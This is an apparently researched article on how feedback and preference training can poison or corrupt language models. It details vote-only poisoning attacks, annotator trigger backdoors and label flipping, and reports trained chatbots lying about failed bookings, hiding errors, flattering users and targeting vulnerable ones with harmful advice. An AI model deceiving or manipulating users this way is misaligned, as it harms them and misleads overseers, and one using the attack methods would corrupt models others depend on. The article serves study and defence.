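Most of these experiments fine-tune a model on data chosen almost entirely for the trait, which is very different from a few bad examples among billions. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in sets of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the examples were bad health advice, but only at 75 per cent for insecure code. Even a full set of 6,000 insecure-code examples would make up less than 0.3 per cent of the data if added to the 2.15 million examples used to fine-tune one version of Olmo 3.

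Mixing in ordinary conversations can also suppress the effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on harmful advice mixed with chat data. Five showed almost no misalignment on unrelated questions, and the sixth gave misaligned answers 18 per cent of the time. These results call for caution, because mixed training data can hide a bad tendency from general tests, as in the seafood experiment.

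Much of what people post online may do less harm to models because of the form it takes. Vetter and colleagues turned human-written pages about domination and villainy into questions and answers and trained models on them. The models became incoherent more often than malicious. When the training data was instead new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same pages, up to 10 per cent of the trained models' answers were misaligned, while most remained coherent. The researchers could not tell whether the question-and-answer structure or the machine-written style caused the difference.

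Someone who wants to change a model's character therefore needs to control a large share of its fine-tuning data or its reward signal, and they can't get either by posting on the public web. A customer of a company's public fine-tuning service can supply every example, but normally changes only their own copy of the model.

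## One user's votes as a way to poison training feedback

An ordinary user cannot put text of their choice directly into a company's fine-tuning data, but may be able to influence training through votes. In *LLM Hypnosis*, a study from MIT, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested how much one malicious user could influence a model using only prompts and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In their simulations, training on a few hundred such votes made a small model favour false statements it had rarely chosen before.

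Developers had some reasons to think this kind of feedback was safe. Honest votes should dilute the votes of one malicious user. Earlier research suggested that preference tuning mainly changes a model's tone, style and refusals, and leaves its knowledge unchanged. Voters also judge answers the model has already written, so they seem unable to teach it anything new.

### Voting on an answer that appears only sometimes

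The attacker gets around this last obstacle with a prompt that makes the model give an ordinary answer about half the time and a false one the other half. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and can downvote the ordinary one. If the company later trains the model on these votes, the model may give the false answer to people who ask about the same subject without the attacker's prompt.

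Tay's users also got a chatbot to repeat sentences of their choice, but here the vote gives the sentence a way into the weights.

The false answer has to appear often enough for the attacker to vote on it, but not every time. If the model were already certain to give it after that prompt, training could not make it more likely there and would barely change the weights. A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the model chooses between only two answers and gives the false one with probability p. Training on an approved false answer pushes the model towards it by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and the false answer appears in a share p of the attempts. So:

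average push per attempt ∝ p(1 − p)

The push is greatest when p is one half, where the formula gives 0.25. At 0.01 or 0.99 it gives about 0.01, so the attacker would need roughly 25 times as many attempts for the same effect.

The change also has to affect other people's conversations. A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that makes an answer more likely after one prompt tends to make it more likely after similar prompts. Hilel and colleagues therefore expected the attack to work better when the attacker's prompt resembled the question other users would ask, and their results supported this.

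### Invented animals, false news and insecure code

Most of the experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested the attack on Qwen 2.5-7B, a model of similar size. In the basic design, they trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that stood in for honest users' votes.

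The researchers first measured an upper bound by giving the attacker direct access to the training data, including the ability to write the answers. They planted false claims about two invented animals, the "wag" and the "drizzle". The trained model chose these claims in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and repeated them in 93 per cent of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent, so a company that checked only general ability would not have noticed the poisoning.

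They then removed this access, so the attacker could only write prompts and vote. The table shows the share of multiple-choice questions on which the model preferred the false or insecure answer.

| Planted material | Attacker's access | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Without poison | With poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | Writes the answers | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
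| Invented animals | Prompts and votes | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, with the users' question added to the prompt | Prompts and votes | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | Prompts and votes | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure code | Prompts and votes | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The false news consisted of four headlines, such as a claim that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9 per cent in a day. Even without poisoned data, the model chose these headlines about a third of the time, which the researchers attribute to its small size. They ran 240 training runs for each mixture of poisoned and ordinary data, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

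In the coding test, the attacker approved programs that connected to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that the site was genuine, a flaw that could let a criminal intercept the data. The test used 2,000 poisoned examples, 40 per cent of the dataset, although Hilel and colleagues conclude that a few hundred votes are enough to change how a model writes code.

### Choosing a false answer and writing one

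The multiple-choice questions about animals offered two answers, so a model that chose at random would pick the false one half the time. The rise from 5 to 51 per cent therefore shows that training removed the model's strong preference for the ordinary answer, but not that the model had come to believe in wags. The 65 per cent result is better evidence that it had learned the claim.

A model can also prefer a false sentence in a two-way choice without ever writing it. Training might raise the sentence's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. That could be enough to make it more likely than the single alternative, but an open question also allows everything else the model could say.

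The revised version of the study tested this by having GPT-4o judge answers to open questions. The judge scored how closely each answer repeated the planted claim and how far it showed subtler signs of the claim's influence:

poison score = 0.7 × explicit repetition + 0.3 × subtle influence

An answer counted as poisoned only if it scored 0.4 or more, so subtly influenced answers did not count. An attack using only prompts and votes had a weak effect on open answers. For this test, the researchers also lowered the learning rate and used three passes through the data to keep the model from breaking down, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

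*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a similar gap with DPO. The researchers poisoned 10 per cent of the preference pairs so that a trigger would make the model speak badly of AI. The models learned to prefer the poisoned answers, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO does not directly maximise the probability of the preferred answer. For an attacker who wants a chatbot to spread a false story, its open-ended answers matter more than its multiple-choice ones.

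### Earlier attacks and the access they needed

In earlier studies of poisoned preference data, the attacker had a job in the training process, controlled the answers, or knew the model in detail.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) imagined an attacker who was a hired annotator. Like the attacker in the MIT study, the annotator could write prompts but had to choose between model-written answers. The annotator added a secret word to harmful requests and marked the more harmful answer as better. The researchers simulated this attack by changing examples in a public dataset of 42,537 comparisons.

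Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5 per cent of the data, was enough to corrupt the reward model. When the secret word was present, its accuracy at recognising the safer answer fell to 42.5 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for an unpoisoned model. But the finished chatbot complied with harmful requests only when about 5 per cent of the data was poisoned. The annotator did not control the new answers that the chatbot generated and was trained on during reinforcement learning. A backdoor limited to one subject, murder, required poisoning only 3 per cent of the data.

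*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied an attacker with more control, who could add complete comparisons, including the answers, to a public dataset that developers might download. The planted answers praised or criticised one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Shell and refugees, and needed no trigger. In each round of training, the model generated 32 answers to each prompt and was fine-tuned on the one that the poisoned reward model scored highest. After three rounds, the attack succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of target, attitude and dataset. Praise was easier to plant than criticism, and in the strongest cases the model praised the target in at least 95 per cent of its answers, even where the target was irrelevant.

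*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires inside knowledge of the model. The researchers first trained a clean copy of the model with DPO and used it to find the comparisons where reversing the label would do the most damage. With a trigger in the prompts, reversing the 0.5 per cent of labels chosen this way had a marked effect, while an attacker choosing at random had to reverse 4 to 5 per cent. The best labels to reverse differed between models, and those for Llama 2 barely overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma. An outsider who cannot inspect the company's model would therefore have trouble copying this attack.

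| Study | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share | Effect on the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and choices between model answers, as an annotator | About 5% | Harmful answers after a trigger |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Whole comparisons, including answers | 1–5% | Praise or criticism of a chosen target |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels selected with knowledge of the model, and triggers in prompts | 0.5% | Harmful answers after a trigger |
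| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels selected with knowledge of the model | About 25% | Harmful answers without a trigger |
| Hilel and colleagues | Prompts and votes, as a user | 9–40% | False claims and insecure code |

The MIT attacker needed the least access but a larger share of the data than most of the other attackers. The shares are not strictly comparable because the studies used different models, training methods and target behaviors.

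These older results also suggest that the vote-only attack depends on how a company uses the votes. KTO trains the chatbot directly on each approved answer, but a company could instead train a reward model on the votes, as Meta did with hearts, and use it to score new answers the chatbot writes. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimated that poisoning the reward model alone would probably work only if the chatbot already mentioned the target in more than 5.3 per cent of its answers. A chatbot that has no information about wags would not describe one as an African animal, so the reward model would have nothing to reinforce. This protection would be weaker if the company reused the attacker's prompts during reinforcement learning, as Rando and Tramèr assumed in their experiment.

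### How much one user could contribute

One person could not supply anywhere near a tenth of all training votes to a large service. Meta trained its model for predicting heart reactions on a million examples, so an attacker would have had to contribute 100,000 of them to reach a tenth, whereas 200 would have made up 0.02 per cent.

That comparison is decisive only if the attack depends on the share of poisoned votes rather than their number, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the false-news experiment, adding five times as much ordinary data reduced the effect of 1,000 poisoned examples by only about 30 per cent. Rando and Tramèr, however, found that training twice on data with 3 per cent poison had a weaker effect than training once on data with 5 per cent, even though the two passes included more poisoned examples in total. They took this as a sign that the share matters more than the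 number.

The ordinary data in the MIT study probably made dilution look less effective than it would be in practice. Zephyr had already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from those ratings, and they were not about the planted subjects. On a real service, other users might approve accurate answers about the S&P 500, which would counteract the false headline. Hardly anyone would vote on answers about an invented animal, so obscure subjects are the easiest to attack, as they are with poisoned web pages.

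Theoretical results are also mixed. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can in some cases make a model trained with existing methods almost arbitrarily bad. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a different analysis, in which an attacker may need to add many comparisons to an existing dataset. Neither result gives the number of votes needed to poison a commercial chatbot.

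The MIT results may also not hold for leading commercial models, which are far larger than the models tested, at about 7 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference in resistance between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to conclude much from about larger systems.

### Limiting what a single rater can do

A company could cap the number of votes it uses from each account. With a limit of ten, an attacker would need 20 accounts to contribute 200 votes. This would stop a casual attacker, but someone who can create accounts easily could avoid the limit. The company could also give new accounts less weight, or discard votes from people who often disagree with trusted raters.

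Hilel and colleagues did not test any of these measures. They acknowledge that companies may already have private filters that block the attack, and say they contacted major providers about it. Their study shows that training on unfiltered votes is vulnerable, but we don't know whether any commercial chatbot is.

The closest test of a filter on individual raters is the SafetyMix experiment by Ju and colleagues, in which removing both bad users and suspect labels worked well against ordinary trolls. But those trolls were wrong most of the time. An attacker who wanted to plant a single false claim could build up a good record by voting honestly on everything else. If nobody else voted on the subject, the attacker would also have the same advantage as the "gaslight" trolls.

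Filters that look for unusual examples have done poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three, mostly borrowed from work on image classifiers, that flagged examples with unusual internal representations, unusual effects on the weights or unusually high training error. None caught most of the poisoned examples. Removing examples with unusually low error caught about 60 per cent of the poisoned labels when the attacker had selected them carefully, but missed most of them when they were chosen at random. *SAFER* (2025) describes an attack that reversed only 0.3 per cent of labels and got past conventional defences.

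Newer proposals change the training itself. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) calculates how much reversing each comparison would affect training, then removes or down-weights those with the greatest potential effect. The researchers tested it on comparisons drawn from Reddit votes and believe it is the first version of DPO designed to resist this kind of deliberate attack. It does not track who supplied each comparison, so it doesn't limit the influence of individual users. It was also built for pairs of answers, so single thumbs-up votes would need a different version.

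Separating the stages of training may be more practical. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that a clean reward model seldom selected the planted answers until they made up most of what the chatbot wrote. They recommend using different sources for the reward model and for fine-tuning, so that one poisoned dataset cannot affect both. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers. A chatbot company could similarly collect new answers to users' questions and ask other people to rate them, but it would lose much of the savings from free votes.

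A company could also look for signs of the vote-only attack. If the attacker puts the false answer in the prompt for the model to repeat, the approved reply will contain the user's own words, and the company could leave votes on such replies out of training. This would discard some useful feedback, because many honest users ask a chatbot to repeat or edit their text. Nobody has measured how well this filter would work against an attacker who expected it.

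### From false beliefs to values

The MIT attacker mostly planted false beliefs rather than changing the model's values. Leaving out a security check is a harmful habit, but the study tested it on only one kind of request. The habit might have led to wider misalignment, as it did in some fine-tuning experiments, but Hilel and colleagues tested only the planted behaviour and general knowledge. In OpenAI's experiments, wider misalignment required a much larger share of insecure code than the 40 per cent used here.

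Some of the older attacks come closer to changing a model's values, because they made models comply with harmful requests on many subjects, though mostly only after a trigger. When Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to make a model more harmful in general without a trigger, they had to reverse about a quarter of the labels even when they chose the most damaging ones, and about half when they chose at random. They call 25 per cent impractical for a real attacker, but honest users could reach that share without planning to if enough of them rewarded the same bad tendency.

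## Simulated users who reward manipulation

A model can learn harmful behaviour from user ratings even when nobody is attacking it. In what researchers call feedback gaming, a model gets good ratings by influencing or misleading the people who give them. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users, the chatbots learned to encourage drug use and lie about failed bookings. One learned to behave badly mainly towards the few users who would reward that behaviour.

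### Raising a score by changing the person who gives it

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) had predicted this kind of problem on theoretical grounds. It considers a news recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions, but also by making its users more predictable, for example by driving away those whose tastes are hard to guess. The paper points out that training on human feedback has the same weakness, because changing people's preferences can make people easier to satisfy.

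An incentive in this sense means only that some behaviour would raise the score, and training may never produce that behaviour. To see when it does, Krueger and colleagues used a game in which an agent chooses again and again whether to cooperate, and its last choice affects its next reward:

reward = (1 if it cooperated last time) − (½ if it cooperates now) − ½

An agent that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. The researchers trained the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many agents side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents now often cooperated under the same scoring rule, partly because this selection favoured those whose earlier choices had set up better rewards. A company that compares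 several versions of a chatbot and keeps the best-rated one adds a similar selection step.

In a simulated news service, the same selection made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests more. Moving each system between separate copies of its environment was meant to stop it from benefiting from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple games but not in the news service.

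Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined what happens when a system can change what its users want. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. If doing nothing earns zero, his total rating after n conspiracy theories is:

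−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

The total becomes positive at the third step, so a system trained to maximise the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps does best by converting him, although he would have objected at the start.

Training a system to consider only the next rating would remove this incentive but leave others. Such a system would keep showing clickbait, which can attract a click now but reduce the user's trust later. Preference tuning has a further problem, because people judge a reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters or misleads them has already influenced their judgement.

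Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found faults in all of them. Counting only Bob's original preferences would protect him if he started as a sceptic, but if he started as a believer it would keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. A stricter rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of Bob would prefer to having no system, but in his case that leaves the system unable to do anything. Banning all influence isn't a good answer either, since teaching and therapy are supposed to change people.

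### Training on simulated ratings

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. They tested it in four settings, which they divided into 28 narrower ones, such as gambling or hotel reservations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 conversation openings.

In most settings, another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini filled this role for advice on risky actions, where the researchers found Llama too unrealistic. In each training round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. They updated the model on these examples with KTO, then used it to produce the next round's conversations.

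Users can reward only replies that the model produces, but repeated training weakens this limit. If users give a slightly more flattering reply a good rating in one round, the model produces such replies more often in the next and may also produce something more extreme. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

The table gives the average ratings before and after training in each setting. In these first experiments, all the users gave ratings that rewarded harmful behaviour.

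| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | A booking that seemed to go well | To hide errors, lie about success or discourage the booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | Conversations in which they took a risk and enjoyed it | To play down the risks | 8.4 | 9.5 |
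| Politics | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking a little heroin before a food critic's visit. The trained model told him it was a great idea. In the booking setting, the tool always failed, but users could not see the error message. The model often told them the booking had succeeded. It also learned to question whether they really wanted to go, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

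The advice setting matched Carroll and colleagues' theory most closely, because the model could raise later ratings by influencing what the user did. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that the user would take the risky action after reading the reply, and the program used that probability to decide at random whether they did. Users who took the action reported a good experience and tended to give higher ratings. The trained model told one transplant patient that missing a dose of anti-rejection medicine probably wouldn't make much difference.

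In the other settings, the model mainly exploited how users already rated replies, without changing their preferences the way the system changed Bob's. Williams and colleagues therefore call this "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in a person. Their results support the claim that training on ratings can reward manipulation, but provide less evidence about whether a chatbot would learn to change people's values over months.

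### Singling out 2 per cent of users

Most people who ask a chatbot for help with an addiction would probably not reward it for encouraging the addiction. But even if only a few would, a simple calculation shows why everyone else's ratings can fail to keep the model honest.

Suppose that 98 per cent of users rate honest advice 0.8 and harmful flattery 0.1, while the other 2 per cent rate honest advice 0.3 and flattery 0.9. The average rating depends on how the model treats each group:

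| Behaviour | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 | 0.790 |
| Always flattering | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.116 |
| Honest except to the 2 per cent | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.802 |

Flattering everyone would sharply lower the average rating, but flattering only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.012. If vulnerable users made up a share p of all users, the gain would be 0.6p, which is positive however small the group is. As long as the model can tell the two groups apart, the honest majority's ratings protect only the majority.

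Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting by giving the model notes about each user, similar to a chatbot's stored memory. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The two groups of simulated users also received different instructions for rating replies. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while treating the others properly.

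The researchers gave this model the same message from two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as open to feedback, the model suggested looking for the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing everything the chatbot told him, it advised him to shout more and said his wife should be more submissive.

The study's ratings for the therapy setting follow the same pattern as the simple calculation. The last column combines the two groups' ratings, weighted at 2 and 98 per cent.

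| Model | Vulnerable users' rating | Other users' rating | Combined rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained with only vulnerable users | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained with 2 per cent vulnerable | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

Training with 2 per cent vulnerable users raised the average rating by about 0.39. Vulnerable users accounted for only 0.04 of that increase, and the rest came from users who received better replies. A company watching the average would see a modest improvement.

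### How the model recognises vulnerable users

If the model can't be sure who is vulnerable, flattery becomes a gamble. With the ratings in the simple example, and a probability q that the user is vulnerable, flattery has the higher expected rating when:

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.3q + 0.8(1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 0.54. Targeting is therefore worthwhile only when the signs of vulnerability are fairly reliable, and they must be more reliable when the vulnerable group is rarer.

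The notes almost stated which users were vulnerable, so Williams and colleagues tried less obvious signs. In one test, the vulnerable users' notes mentioned that they liked red, and the other users' notes mentioned that they liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour even faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. The researchers suggest that calling a user gullible may at first make a model more careful. In other tests they removed the notes, leaving only differences in the users' messages. When the differences were subtle, the model had trouble telling the groups apart after one message but did better after a second.

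Half of the users in these follow-up tests were vulnerable, so the tests do not show that the model could find a 2 per cent minority from subtle signs. In the two hardest tests, about 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of those with other users. With equal groups, about 79 per cent of the people who received harmful replies would be vulnerable, well above the 54 per cent needed for flattery to raise the average rating in the simple example. If only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable and the model's error rates stayed the same, the figure would be about 7 per cent, and the targeting would lower the average rating. A model trained on such a population might instead learn to flatter only when the signs of vulnerability were very clear.

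### Remedies that worked poorly

The researchers first tried adding examples of safe behaviour, taken from two public collections of safety preferences, to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. As with the backdoors that survived clean training, the likely reason is that the examples did not cover the situations in which the harmful behaviour appeared.

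The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check conversations before training and veto the harmful ones. One version used a general instruction to look for harm, and another used a list of principles. A third scored harm from 1 to 5 and removed conversations that scored above 2. The fourth added vetoed conversations to the thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best, and using them together did not combine their advantages.

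In the booking setting, the veto could stop the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking. For example, when the ticket system failed for a user who wanted to see *Swan Lake*, the model did not mention the error and suggested that the ballet might be too slow for them. A user given a false confirmation would find out at the theatre, but one who decided not to go might never learn that the booking had failed.

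The checker could see error messages that users could not, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It still missed much of the subtler behaviour, both in this setting and in the advice setting.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline ones that remained. Filtering doesn't change what users prefer, so if they always give the best rating to the most flattering of the permitted replies, each round of training still pushes the model towards more flattery.

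### What standard tests found

Williams and colleagues then gave the trained models three public tests, on which higher scores are worse. The first measured whether a model changed its answers to quiz questions when the user suggested an answer. The second measured whether its comments on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics depended on the user's opinion of the work. The third measured how often it completed a sentence with toxic language.

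| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in comments | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 per cent vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

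The tests detected some of the problems. Two of the three scores rose for the therapy model trained only with vulnerable users, and one rose clearly for the politics model. But the model that targeted 2 per cent of users and the one that lied about bookings both looked as safe as the original. The therapy model trained with added safety data still encouraged harmful behaviour, yet it had the best toxicity score of all, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the added data had worked.

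Checking conversations like those used in training would be more informative. GPT-4o-mini could recognise open encouragement of harm in therapy talk, but it was less reliable with subtle persuasion. Outside testers usually can't do this check because they don't know what the training conversations looked like. They could still repeat the comparison used with Mateo by sending the same message with different stored notes about the user and comparing the replies.

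The researchers also asked a model trained with users of whom 10 per cent were vulnerable to write out its reasoning before replying. Williams and colleagues report in the study's preprint that the model almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user in this reasoning, and sometimes openly proposed deceiving users for their own benefit. They warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it produces its answers, so these passages are weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. The passages do suggest that a monitor that takes the stated reasons at face value would miss the problem.

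### How far the behaviour spread

Some of the trained models behaved differently in settings they had not been trained on, which is the kind of evidence needed to show a change in values. The model trained on advice lied consistently about bookings, and its average rating in the booking setting was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The political users rated the therapy model trained only with vulnerable users 9.6, almost the same as the model trained on politics. These models seem to have become more willing in general to please users at the expense of truth or safety, although the same researchers created all the settings and used similar simulated users in each.

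The effect did not always spread to other settings. Training on bookings did not raise ratings in therapy conversations, and the therapy model trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users earned about the same ratings as the original model in booking and politics. But users in those two settings had no notes describing them as gullible, so the test could not show whether the model would target gullible users there.

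Williams and colleagues compare this targeting to a backdoor whose trigger is a type of user instead of a secret phrase. Ordinary training on ratings can create this trigger without anyone planting it. They suggest that a user could, deliberately or by accident, train a model to behave harmfully only towards people who share that user's profile.

### How realistic the experiment was

The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in real products. Models wrote the simulated users' messages and ratings, and the researchers instructed those models to reward particular kinds of harm. The booking tool never worked, and users who took a risky action always enjoyed it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge these problems and argue that the ratings only have to be realistic for a small minority of people.

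The way the experiment selected conversations may also have given that minority unusual influence. Only the best-rated 6.25 per cent of conversations became thumbs-up examples. If flattered users made up 2 per cent of the total and all gave the highest ratings, they would supply nearly a third of those examples. On a real service, their influence would depend on how often they voted. Lonely or dependent people could cast a disproportionate share of the votes if they use a chatbot more than others do, but the experiment did not test this.

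Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour from the ratings. These are small models from 2024, and a more capable model might be better at both following its safety training and recognising vulnerable people. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, where theory suggests that manipulation might be worse. That training was unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm than training on one or two turns.

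The researchers did not test the method on real people, because repeated training and testing would have been expensive and could have harmed participants. As the closest evidence, they cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which preference tuning led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. The study supports the idea that training on real people's feedback can teach a model to mislead them, but not that the model learns to target particular people, since it usually has no information about the evaluator who will judge its reply.

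The evidence that some real users might reward harmful flattery is weaker. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user saying that people begin to accept a chatbot's manipulation out of loneliness. Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They think training for engagement could have contributed to one of these cases, but they relied on published screenshots and could not examine the model.

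Meta's experiment with heart reactions used real users' feedback but added a separate safety score, so it is a poor comparison to Williams and colleagues' main experiments, where the simulated users' ratings were the only reward. The deployed case that most resembles their warning is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic.

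## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI withdrew this version within days because it flattered people and endorsed bad decisions. This is the best-documented case in which ordinary users' ratings, rather than an attack, helped to change a widely used model. OpenAI's accounts do not establish how much of the change the votes caused.

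### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Users complained almost at once. One of them mockingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". This exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. When another user asked whether they were one of the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realised, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People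 Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a company places in the model's context before each conversation. This quickly reduced the flattery without changing the weights. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was sycophantic too. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, dates the restored version to November 2024, but the Times and the Journal both date it to March.

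### The new reward signal

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, described the training. OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single update. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' votes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

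A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average:

total reward = (1 − w) × primary score + w × approval score

Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If one change gives approval a weight of 0.2 and leaves the rest to the primary signal, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change of the same size raises the weight to 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68. The flattering reply wins whenever the weight is above one third, so a team that tested each change alone would not have seen it win. OpenAI's changes to memory and data probably didn't act through the reward so simply.

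Users may also have rated flattery higher than hired annotators would have. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI training, suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply. A ChatGPT user who asks for advice on a business plan is often rating praise for their own plan, which an annotator would have little reason to enjoy.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

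OpenAI confirmed that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, but the contribution of the votes is much less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It could have separated the causes with an ablation, which means retraining the model with one change left out and comparing the results, but neither post reports one.

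Hill and Valentino-DeVries state the cause more firmly, writing that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that the problem came from giving too much weight to conversations users had liked. Employees may have seen evidence that the company didn't publish, but the article describes no experiment that would separate the effect of the votes from the effects of the other changes.

The March version was already sycophantic without the new signal, so the signal was probably not the only cause and may have strengthened an existing tendency. Users may have influenced the March version by another route. People involved in the training told the Journal that OpenAI had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices, but the Journal does not date these comparisons. OpenAI's first post also describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as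 a normal part of how it teaches its models, which is hard to reconcile with the second post's description of them as an additional signal.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, including an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results.

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
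|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of many candidates |
| Expert testing | Conversations with experienced staff | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
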